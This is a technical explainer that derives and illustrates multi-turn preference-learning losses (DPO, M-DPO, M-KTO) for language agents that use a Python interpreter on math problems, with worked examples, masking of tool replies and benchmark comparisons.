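# Iterative preference learning for language agents that use tools and solve mathematical problems

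## Tool-using language agents and learning from preferences

A language agent is a large language model that works on a task by alternating between writing text and reading replies from an outside source, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a customer. The model produces only text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs the commands in that text and adds the results to what the model reads before it writes again.

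Iterative preference learning is one way to train language agents that use tools. The agent attempts each task several times, a person or a program marks one attempt as better than another, and training shifts probability from the worse attempt towards the better one. The newly trained agent then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. The method comes from work on chatbots and text summaries, where *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the loss function that most later work builds on. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to models that solve mathematics problems using Python. Much of the difficulty in adapting it arises because the loss assumes a single reply to a single prompt, whereas an agent's attempt can alternate several times between the model's text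 and the output of its tools.

### An attempt as a sequence of turns

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find the total. In the set-up of Xiong and colleagues, the model first writes some reasoning and a short program, which might halve 48, add 48 and print the sum. The interpreter runs the program and returns 72. The model then writes 72 as its final answer, inside a marker that ends the attempt.

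Whatever the model writes between two outside replies is a *turn*, here written $a_h$ for the turn numbered $h$. The reply that comes back is an *observation*, $o_h$. The *state* $s_h$ is everything on the page when the model starts turn $h$: the problem $x$ and all the turns and observations so far. So

$$s_1 = x, \qquad s_{h+1} = (s_h, a_h, o_h),$$

and a complete attempt, or *trajectory*, is

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, o_{H-1}, a_H).$$

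The attempt at the clips problem has two turns and one observation, so $H = 2$. Xiong and colleagues stop any attempt after six turns. A *rollout* is a run of the model that produces a trajectory or finishes a partial one.

The *policy* is the model, viewed as a rule that gives each possible next turn a probability $\pi(a_h \mid s_h)$. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm, which all the losses below use, is a sum over tokens. In reinforcement learning, this setup is called a Markov decision process, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This holds almost by construction for a language agent, since the state contains the entire history.

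A solution written without tools is a sequence of reasoning *steps* with no outside observations between them.

### Imitation and its limits

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates recorded attempts by a person or a stronger model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, wrote that most language agents still learned this way. For recorded pairs of state and action the loss is

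$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Minimising it raises the probability of each recorded turn, given the state in which the demonstrator wrote it. This is a good way to teach the form of a task. A model that has never seen a given tool's format will not invent it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, and a search agent described there needed SFT before reinforcement learning had anything well-formed to grade.

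Observations are normally left out of this sum because the agent never has to write them. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) tested this convention by training models on 50,000 recorded command-line sessions, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens, and comparing the usual loss with one that also covered the observations. After SFT, the two 4-billion-parameter models solved 4.5% and 4.4% of a set of new command-line tasks in a single attempt. After identical reinforcement learning, the model trained to predict observations solved 7.2%, against 5.6% for the other. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained to predict observations did slightly worse than the other on single attempts but better with sixteen attempts per task.

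Neither version fixes the main weakness of imitation, which is that the loss contains no bad actions. Suppose the model often misreads the clips problem and doubles 48 instead of halving it. Training on a demonstration raises the probability of halving. It lowers the probability of doubling only because probabilities must sum to one, and it does the same to every other continuation the demonstrator did not use, including harmless rewordings. The data don't identify doubling as a mistake this model tends to make or include the consequences of that mistake.

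Errors also accumulate over an attempt. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave the classic account, with robots and video games in mind: a learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states an expert visits can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, because one mistake takes it into states that the expert's data never covered. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, state a version for language agents, with an extra cost of at most

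$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon .$$

Before turn $h$ the agent has had $h-1$ chances to leave the demonstrated path, so the probability that it has left is at most $(h-1)\varepsilon$. In the worst case every state after it leaves is bad, and adding these probabilities over the turns gives the formula. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the expected number of bad states is at most 0.3 over six turns and at most 8.7 over thirty.

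This is a worst case, and mistakes in real tasks often do less damage. If a program crashes, the interpreter returns an error message and a competent model can fix the bug. Ross and colleagues show that the total loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the learner's error rate is low in the states it reaches itself and an expert could recover from its mistakes within a few steps. The first condition depends on the training data, and expert recordings alone do not meet it. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), repetition of failed actions fell from 74% to 8% when a teacher model corrected the agent in states the agent had reached itself. This supports training on the agent's own attempts, the usual source of preference pairs for agents, though it is not evidence for preference training itself.

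### Preferences and the reference model

A *preference pair* consists of two outputs for the same context, one marked as preferred, $y_w$, and one as rejected, $y_l$. To learn from such pairs one needs a link between the quality of the outputs and the marks. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

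Two outputs with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and an output whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred. Because the probability depends only on the difference in rewards, adding the same amount to the rewards of all outputs for a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. The derivation below relies on this fact.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the policy to maximise

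$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's outputs, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among outputs that the reward model can judge accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, which somewhat weakens the first reason but not the second.

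The best policy under this objective has an exact form. Write

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

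A smaller $\beta$ lets the optimal policy move further from the reference model. If the reference model solves the clips problem in 40% of attempts, and a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy succeeds 52% of the time with $\beta = 2$, 83% with $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. But the formula only reweights what the reference model can already produce, so an attempt with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward.

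### The loss for a single response

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of it. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $\Delta_\theta(y)$ for the distance that training has moved the log-probability of a response:

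$$\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences then means minimising, on average over the pairs,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Each of the two terms inside is an *implicit reward*, defined as $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Training requires neither fitting a separate reward model nor sampling from the policy.

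Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, works through one pair of responses with $\beta = 0.1$. Both responses explain quantum entanglement to a child, but the same figures could apply equally to a right and a wrong written answer to the clips problem.

| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −16.1 | −15.3 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
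| Rejected response | −12.5 | −12.8 | 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03 |

The margin is 0.08 − (−0.03) = 0.11. Since $\sigma(0.11) \approx 0.527$, the loss is $-\log 0.527 \approx 0.64$. At the start of training, when the trained and reference models are identical, the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so training has made a little progress on this pair. The trained model still gives the rejected response about 12 times the probability of the preferred one, down from about 37 times under the reference model. The DPO loss depends on how the probabilities change relative to the reference, so a falling loss does not by itself mean that the model now writes the better answer. The loss can fall even while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

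Each training update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. The update is weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The Bradley-Terry model only roughly fits preferences labelled by an automatic answer checker. With rewards of 1 and 0, it predicts that a correct answer will be preferred to a wrong one 73% of the time, whereas the checker prefers the correct one every time. When the labels never contradict each other, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, so no finite gap minimises it. In practice, both $\beta$ and the length of training have to limit the gap. Xiong and colleagues tested their model on held-out problems every 50 updates and typically found the best version between 150 and 600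 updates.

### From a response to a trajectory

Suppose the model makes two more attempts at the clips problem. In the first, it misspells a variable name and the interpreter returns an error message. The model then corrects the program, gets 72, and gives 72 as its answer in a third turn. In the other attempt, the program correctly prints the May sales, 24, but the model leaves out the April sales and gives 24 as the total. The three-turn attempt is preferred because its final answer is correct. Using this pair in the unmodified DPO loss causes three problems.

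The single-response loss sums log-probabilities over every token of the response, which here would include the error message written by the interpreter rather than the model. Training would then raise the probability of the error message along with that of the repair. Xiong and colleagues saw badly written code produce long, garbled output, and they argue that training a model to predict such output harms its reasoning. Whether the interpreter's tokens can be left out of the loss depends on how the environment produces its replies.

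Because success is known only at the end, an *outcome label* judges an attempt by its final result alone. The label is 1 if the last turn contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. It is easy to compute and needs no human reader, but it applies the same judgment to every turn. The misspelled program counts as preferred because its attempt ended correctly, and the sound calculation of the May sales counts as rejected because its attempt did not. An attempt with wrong reasoning can also be labelled 1. For example, a program that doubles 48 to 96 and then subtracts 24 still prints the right answer, 72. Xiong and colleagues saw models output a memorised answer after faulty working, and they discarded "correct" attempts in which the model had ignored an error message just before answering.

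A *process label* judges a single step or turn. People can supply such labels at considerable expense, or a program can estimate them by running the model $N$ times from just after the turn in question and counting how often it finishes correctly:

$$r(s_h, a_h) = \frac{\text{number of continuations that reach the right answer}}{N}.$$

If seven of ten continuations from the turn that printed 24 go on to add the April figure, that turn scores 0.7, even though the original attempt failed. Scoring this way requires $N$ further rollouts for every turn judged. The score also depends on how well the model can finish the problem, so a correct turn early in a hard problem can score close to zero. And because the score is based on final answers, correct answers reached by luck still raise it.

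Finally, the two attempts differ in length. Multi-turn derivations usually assume that every trajectory has the same number of turns, $H$, and Xiong and colleagues treat a shorter one as staying in a final state until turn $H$. This simplifies the algebra but does not equalize the number of tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, an average shift of 0.01 in log-probability per token changes the implicit reward of a 200-token attempt by 0.2 and that of a 1,000-token attempt by 1.0, so the longer attempt can dominate the margin even though the average change per token is the same. Dividing by length would remove the imbalance, but the loss would no longer follow from the objective above.

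## The training loss for several turns when the tool's replies are fixed

The simplest way to extend DPO to whole attempts is to add up the log-probabilities of the model's turns and leave out the interpreter's output. This gives the right loss as long as the text so far determines the tool's next reply. Xiong and colleagues derived both this condition and the loss, which they call multi-turn DPO (M-DPO). They started from an objective like that of ordinary DPO and solved it one turn at a time, beginning with the last.

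### Solving the last turn first

Let $u(\tau)$ be the utility of a complete trajectory, for instance 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The objective subtracts a penalty at every turn for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,u(\tau) - \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big].$$

The average runs over problems, the model's turns and the tool's replies. Training can change only the turns.

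Suppose the agent has reached its last turn. The state $s_H$ is now fixed and one piece of text remains to be written, so this is the single-response problem again, with $s_H$ as the prompt. The best policy reweights the reference model by $e^{u/\beta}$, and the best score the agent can expect from this state is

$$V_H(s_H) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_H)\, e^{u(s_H, a)/\beta}.$$

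This is the *value* of the state: the expected utility minus the expected penalty, if the model writes its last turn optimally.

The turn before it earns no utility of its own. It matters only through the state it leads to, so its worth, written $Q$, is the value of the next state averaged over the replies the tool might give. With $Q$ in place of $u$, choosing this turn is a single-response problem too. Working backwards to the first turn gives

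$$Q_H(s_H, a_H) = u(\tau), \qquad Q_h(s_h, a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big] \ \text{ for every earlier turn},$$

$$V_h(s_h) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_h)\, e^{Q_h(s_h,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a_h \mid s_h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)\, e^{(Q_h(s_h,a_h) - V_h(s_h))/\beta}.$$

Xiong and colleagues point out that $Q$ without the penalty term is the process label that scores a turn by the share of continuations reaching the right answer. More exactly, if the reference model writes the continuations, $Q$ approaches this share as $\beta$ becomes very large and the optimal policy approaches the reference. For smaller $\beta$, $Q$ is higher because it is calculated for the optimal policy, which also does better than the reference on later turns.

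### From values back to probabilities

The sums above run over every possible turn, so nobody can compute them for a language model. DPO avoids the same obstacle by solving for the reward in terms of the policy, and that works here as well. Write $\Delta^*(a_h) = \log \pi^*(a_h \mid s_h) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)$ for the log-ratio of one turn under the optimal policy. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $Q_h = \beta \Delta^*(a_h) + V_h(s_h)$. For an attempt with two turns, this means

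$$\mathbb{E}_{o_1}\big[V_2(s_2)\big] = \beta\,\Delta^*(a_1) + V_1(x), \qquad u(\tau) = \beta\,\Delta^*(a_2) + V_2(s_2).$$

The second equation contains the value of the state the agent actually reached. The first contains the average value of the states it might have reached. Adding the two, or all $H$ of them in the general case, gives

$$u(\tau) = \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Delta^*(a_h) \;+\; V_1(x) \;+\; \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Big( V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big] \Big).$$

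The first sum is the implicit reward of the trajectory and covers only text the model wrote. $V_1(x)$ depends only on the problem, so it cancels in a comparison of two attempts at the same problem, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ does in ordinary DPO. The last sum is a residual that measures how much better or worse the tool's replies turned out than the average reply to the same turns.

If the history determines the tool's reply, the average covers only one possible reply, so every term of the residual is zero. The Python interpreter used by Xiong and colleagues nearly always meets this condition. For each new program, it reruns all the earlier code in the attempt in order and returns only what the new program printed or its error message. The same sequence of programs therefore gets the same reply, unless one of them draws random numbers or reads the clock.

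Now put the trainable policy in place of the optimal one, as in ordinary DPO, and write $\Delta_\theta(a_h)$ for its log-ratio at one turn. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the M-DPO loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Delta_\theta(a^w_h) \;-\; \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Delta_\theta(a^l_h)\Big)\Big],$$

where $w$ marks the preferred trajectory and $l$ the rejected one.

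A much shorter derivation gives the same formula. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the model's probabilities for its turns and the tool's probabilities for its replies. Substituting this product into the single-response loss cancels the tool's factors, because they don't depend on which model calls the tool. But they also cancel when the replies are random, and in that case the residual is not zero and the loss can lead to the wrong policy. The longer derivation is still useful because it shows when the formula can be trusted.

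### A worked example with two turns

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the utility is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In its first turn, the reference model writes program A or program B, each with probability 0.5. The interpreter returns a fixed output for each program. The reference model then answers correctly 80% of the time after A and 20% after B.

Start with the last turn. After A, the value of the state is $\log(0.8e + 0.2) \approx 0.865$, and after B it is $\log(0.2e + 0.8) \approx 0.295$. Since the replies are fixed, these are also the $Q$ values of the two programs. The optimal policy picks A with probability

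$$\frac{0.5\,e^{0.865}}{0.5\,e^{0.865} + 0.5\,e^{0.295}} \approx 0.639,$$

and the value of the first state is the logarithm of the denominator, about 0.620. In the second turn the optimal policy answers correctly 91.6% of the time after A and 40.5% of the time after B.

| Trajectory | Probability, reference | Probability, optimal | Log-ratio, turn 1 | Log-ratio, turn 2 | Sum | Sum + 0.620 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
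| A, right answer | 0.40 | 0.585 | 0.245 | 0.135 | 0.380 | 1 |
| A, wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.054 | 0.245 | −0.865 | −0.620 | 0 |
| B, right answer | 0.10 | 0.146 | −0.325 | 0.705 | 0.380 | 1 |
| B, wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.215 | −0.325 | −0.295 | −0.620 | 0 |

For all four trajectories, the summed log-ratios plus the first state's value equal the utility exactly. The optimal policy makes every successful trajectory 1.46 times as probable as before and every failed one 0.54 times as probable, whichever program it began with. Program A becomes more probable only because more of its continuations succeed. Overall success rises from 50% to 73.1%, and subtracting the penalty of 0.111 from 0.731 gives 0.620, the first state's value.

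The example also shows how a label on the final answer can teach the model something about its first turn. If we draw one successful and one failed attempt at random from the reference model, A succeeded and B failed in 64% of such pairs, and the reverse happened in 4%. In the remaining 32%, both attempts began with the same program, so its log-ratio cancels out of the loss and the pair carries no information about the first turn. Among the informative pairs, those in which A succeeded outnumber those in which B succeeded by 16 to 1. The label helps only on average, because each pair in which B happened to succeed pushes the first turn in the wrong direction.

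Under the optimal policy, the margin between any right and any wrong trajectory is 1 and the loss on each pair is 0.313, down from 0.693 at the start. An answer checker's labels never contradict each other, so training on them would push the margin past 1.

### Errors in the printed formulas

Anyone implementing M-DPO should use the loss in the version that Xiong and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, which correctly subtracts the rejected trajectory's log-ratios from the preferred trajectory's. Their 2024 preprint reverses the order, so minimising its loss would make failed attempts more probable. In the example above, the optimal policy would have a loss of 1.313 under the preprint's formula, higher than the untrained reference model's 0.693. Slides presenting the work also reverse the order, even for ordinary single-response DPO.

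The preprint also omits the coefficient $\beta$ (which the paper writes as $\eta$) where it solves for $Q$ and in the lines directly after, but includes it again when it sums over the turns. The omission makes no difference when $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same two-program example has a first-state value of 0.931, and the log-ratios of a successful trajectory sum to 0.693. The correct formula gives $0.1 \times 0.693 + 0.931 = 1$. Without the coefficient, the result would be 1.62, a utility that no trajectory can have. The conference version restores $\beta$.

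### Masking the tool's replies

In practice, M-DPO differs from ordinary DPO by a mask, a list that marks which tokens count towards the loss. A sample problem in the code of Xiong and colleagues asks how much more nine adults pay for a play at \$11 each than seven children at \$7 each. The model writes a program, the interpreter returns 50, and the model gives 50 as the answer. The data format stores the problem and the interpreter's reply as user messages. The training code labels every token in those messages −100, so the loss skips the interpreter's 50 but includes the 50 in the model's answer.

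Masked tokens stay in the model's input. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, states that later turns must be able to use the retrieved rows, although the rows contribute nothing to the objective. The mask has to line up exactly with the tokens. *What Broke & Why* recommends building it segment by segment while the trajectory is being generated, then checking in code that the mask and the token list are the same length and that at least one token counts toward the loss.

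Without the mask, the quantity inside the M-DPO loss gains an extra term,

$$\beta \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Delta_\theta(o^w_h) - \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Delta_\theta(o^l_h),$$

where $\Delta_\theta(o_h)$ is the log-ratio the model assigns to the text of a reply. The model can now lower the loss by getting better at predicting the replies in preferred attempts and worse at predicting those in rejected ones, without changing anything it would do. Suppose the replies in the preferred attempt gain 10 in log-probability and those in the rejected attempt lose 10. With $\beta = 0.1$ this alone raises the margin by 2. The weight on the pair, which is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so the model's own turns receive about a quarter of the training signal they had before.

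Some of what the model learns this way is also false. In the failed attempt at the clips problem, the interpreter correctly printed 24 as half of 48 before the model left out the April sales. Unmasked DPO lowers the probability of the whole attempt, including the 24, so it trains the model to assign a lower probability to a correct result.

Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the problem to garbled output. Ordinary errors cause less trouble because their interpreter returns only the error message, typically under 20 tokens. They compared only two settings, a full mask and no mask, so their scores don't separate the effect of garbled text from the effects of the other two causes.

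Studies of online reinforcement learning, where the model trains continuously on fresh attempts scored by a reward, mostly agree that masking helps. *Search-R1* (2025), which trains models to use a search engine, found that masking the retrieved text made training steadier and consistently improved results for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 36.07 on seven question-answering sets with masking and 34.53 without, although two of the seven scores were identical. The effect was far larger in *Tool-Star* (2025), where a model of similar size used both search and Python, and its reward quickly collapsed to −1 without the mask. *Tool-Star* suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable than feedback from one. For supervised fine-tuning, *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports mixed results from training on unmasked research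 trajectories and an immediate improvement once the search results were masked.

In experiments on command-line sessions, Zhang and colleagues found that learning to predict observations during SFT mostly helped later reinforcement learning. They also found that SFT on actions alone left the model worse at predicting terminal output than before any fine-tuning. These findings are compatible with the result above, though they seem to contradict it. The loss Zhang and colleagues used always raises the probability of the terminal's actual output, whereas unmasked DPO raises it for the preferred attempt and lowers it for the rejected one.

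Even when the target is always the true reply, giving its prediction too much weight can harm training. *ECHO* (2026) adds a separate loss for predicting terminal output during reinforcement learning. At a weight of 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from learning about the environment. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the true observations in such training with mismatched ones, and found that the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts rose even when the reward carried no information about the environment. If predicting replies is useful, it can have a separate loss, so these results are not a reason to leave replies unmasked in a preference loss.

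### What masking adds to the scores

Xiong and colleagues tested the mask by running iterative DPO with and without it, starting from the same fine-tuned models. They did the same for KTO, a loss for unpaired examples explained below. The scores are percentages of problems solved on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, and on MATH, a harder set with 5,000 test problems in subjects from algebra to calculus. Each cell gives the GSM8K score first, then the MATH score.

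| Model | SFT | DPO, unmasked | M-DPO | KTO, unmasked | M-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 80.6 / 49.0 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 80.2 / 48.6 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.3 / 46.3 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 85.4 / 52.9 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

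Masking adds 2.2 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH for Gemma-1.1-7B. The corresponding gains are 2.4 and 1.2 points for CodeGemma, 2.5 and 2.4 for Mistral, and 1.1 and 1.4 for Gemma-2. Even without masking, DPO beats SFT on both tests for all four models. Masking accounts for between a third and a little over half of M-DPO's total gain over SFT, depending on the model and the test.

Any one of these gaps could be partly chance. A score near 83% on 1,319 problems has a standard error of about one point, and the table gives a single score per model and test, with no repeated training runs. Xiong and colleagues also noticed that scores varied slightly with the Python environment, the numerical precision and even the virtual machine, so they kept the environment and machine fixed throughout. The stronger evidence is that masking scored higher in all sixteen comparisons, eight with DPO and eight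 with KTO. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share the same problems and starting models, but this pattern would be unlikely if masking had no effect.

The gaps also reflect more than one round of training. Each model generates its own attempts for the later rounds, so after the first round the masked and unmasked versions learn from different data, and an early advantage can grow.

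### M-KTO, the variant for unpaired examples

DPO needs a good and a bad attempt at the same problem. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a loss that needs only single outputs, each marked desirable or undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO the reference point is roughly how far the model has moved on typical outputs, and the loss compares how far the model has moved on a given output with that reference point.

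Because the implicit reward of a trajectory is just a sum over its turns when replies are fixed, Xiong and colleagues could carry KTO over to agents directly. Let $\rho_\theta(\tau) = \sum_h \Delta_\theta(a_h)$ be the summed log-ratios of the model's turns, with the tool's replies masked. The reference point is

$$z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big],$$

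and the M-KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\lambda_\tau - v(\tau)\big], \qquad v(\tau) = \begin{cases} \lambda_+\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_\theta(\tau) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is desirable},\\ \lambda_-\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho_\theta(\tau))\big) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is undesirable}. \end{cases}$$

The constants $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ set how much good and bad attempts count. The term $\lambda_\tau$ is whichever of the two applies to the attempt, and it only keeps the loss from going negative.

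The preprint also has an error here. It multiplies the summed log-ratios by $\beta$ twice, once when defining the implicit reward and again inside $\sigma$, but multiplies $z_0$ by $\beta$ only once. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios would have a tenth of their correct weight relative to the reference point. The original KTO loss applies $\beta$ once, as above. According to the notes with Xiong and colleagues' code, their training program differs from standard KTO only in the mask, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

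In the two-program example, the optimal policy has $z_0 = 0.111$. With both $\lambda$ set to 1, a successful trajectory has a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.380 - 0.111) \approx 0.433$ and a failed one has a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.111 + 0.620) \approx 0.325$. Both losses start at 0.5. If training only made the model drift from the reference overall, $z_0 $ would rise too and cancel much of the gain on successful trajectories. To make progress, the model has to raise the probability of successful trajectories by more than it drifts overall.

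Computing the reference point $z_0$ exactly would require fresh samples at every update. For single responses, Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little compute, and they treat it as a constant when updating the model. Removing the reference point lowered one model's GSM8K score from 53.5% to 49.5%.

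KTO and DPO also differ in how they weight examples that the model gets badly wrong. DPO puts the most weight on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, whereas KTO's weight is largest near the reference point and fades in both directions. If the quantity inside $\sigma$ is −5, the DPO weight is 0.993 of its maximum, while the KTO weight is under 3% of its own. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, which occur in mathematics because faulty working sometimes ends in the right number. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are merely hard to learn.

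M-KTO improves on SFT for all four models, by 2.0 to 4.6 points on GSM8K and 3.2 to 4.0 on MATH. Masking improves KTO by 0.4 to 1.6 points, a smaller gain than DPO gets from it. M-DPO scores higher than M-KTO in six of the eight comparisons, ties in one and scores 0.1 points lower in the other. The largest differences are on Gemma-1.1-7B, at 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH.

This order is surprising because Ethayarajh and colleagues had found that KTO did much better than DPO on GSM8K, scoring 53.5% against 40.0%, after training the same model on general chat data. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, may be part of the explanation. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually works best at two to ten times the rate that suits DPO. Xiong and colleagues tuned the rate for M-DPO and kept mostly the same settings for M-KTO, so M-KTO may have been undertrained.

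The experiment also gave M-KTO little chance to use its main advantage, which is that it can learn from unpaired attempts. M-KTO trained on one right and one wrong attempt per problem, the same data as M-DPO. Problems that the model always or never solves provide no such pairs, but KTO could still learn from those attempts. In chat training, KTO still outperformed DPO with a 7-billion-parameter model after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and raised $\lambda_+$ to compensate.

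## Random replies and trajectories of unequal length

A Python interpreter nearly always gives the same reply to the same code, as M-DPO requires, but many other environments are less predictable. A customer can answer the same question in two ways, a search engine can rank pages differently from day to day, and a request that worked earlier can time out. The residual in the M-DPO derivation is then no longer zero, and training rewards or penalizes the agent for random variation in the replies.

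### How luck enters the comparison

In this version of the two-program example, with $\beta = 1$, the only change is that program A now calls an online service that returns a useful reply half the time and a useless one otherwise. The reference model answers correctly 80% of the time after the useful reply and 20% of the time after the useless one. Program B still gets a fixed reply, after which the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time.

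The two states that can follow A have values of 0.865 and 0.295, so the $Q$ value of A is their average, 0.580. A useful reply leads to a value 0.285 above this average, and a useless one to a value 0.285 below it. The optimal policy now picks A with probability 0.571 instead of 0.639, and the value of the first state is 0.448.

| Trajectory | Sum of log-ratios, optimal policy | Sum + 0.448 | Residual | Utility |
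|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, useful reply, right answer | 0.267 | 0.715 | 0.285 | 1 |
| A, useful reply, wrong answer | −0.733 | −0.285 | 0.285 | 0 |
| A, useless reply, right answer | 0.837 | 1.285 | −0.285 | 1 |
| A, useless reply, wrong answer | −0.163 | 0.285 | −0.285 | 0 |
| B, right answer | 0.552 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, wrong answer | −0.448 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

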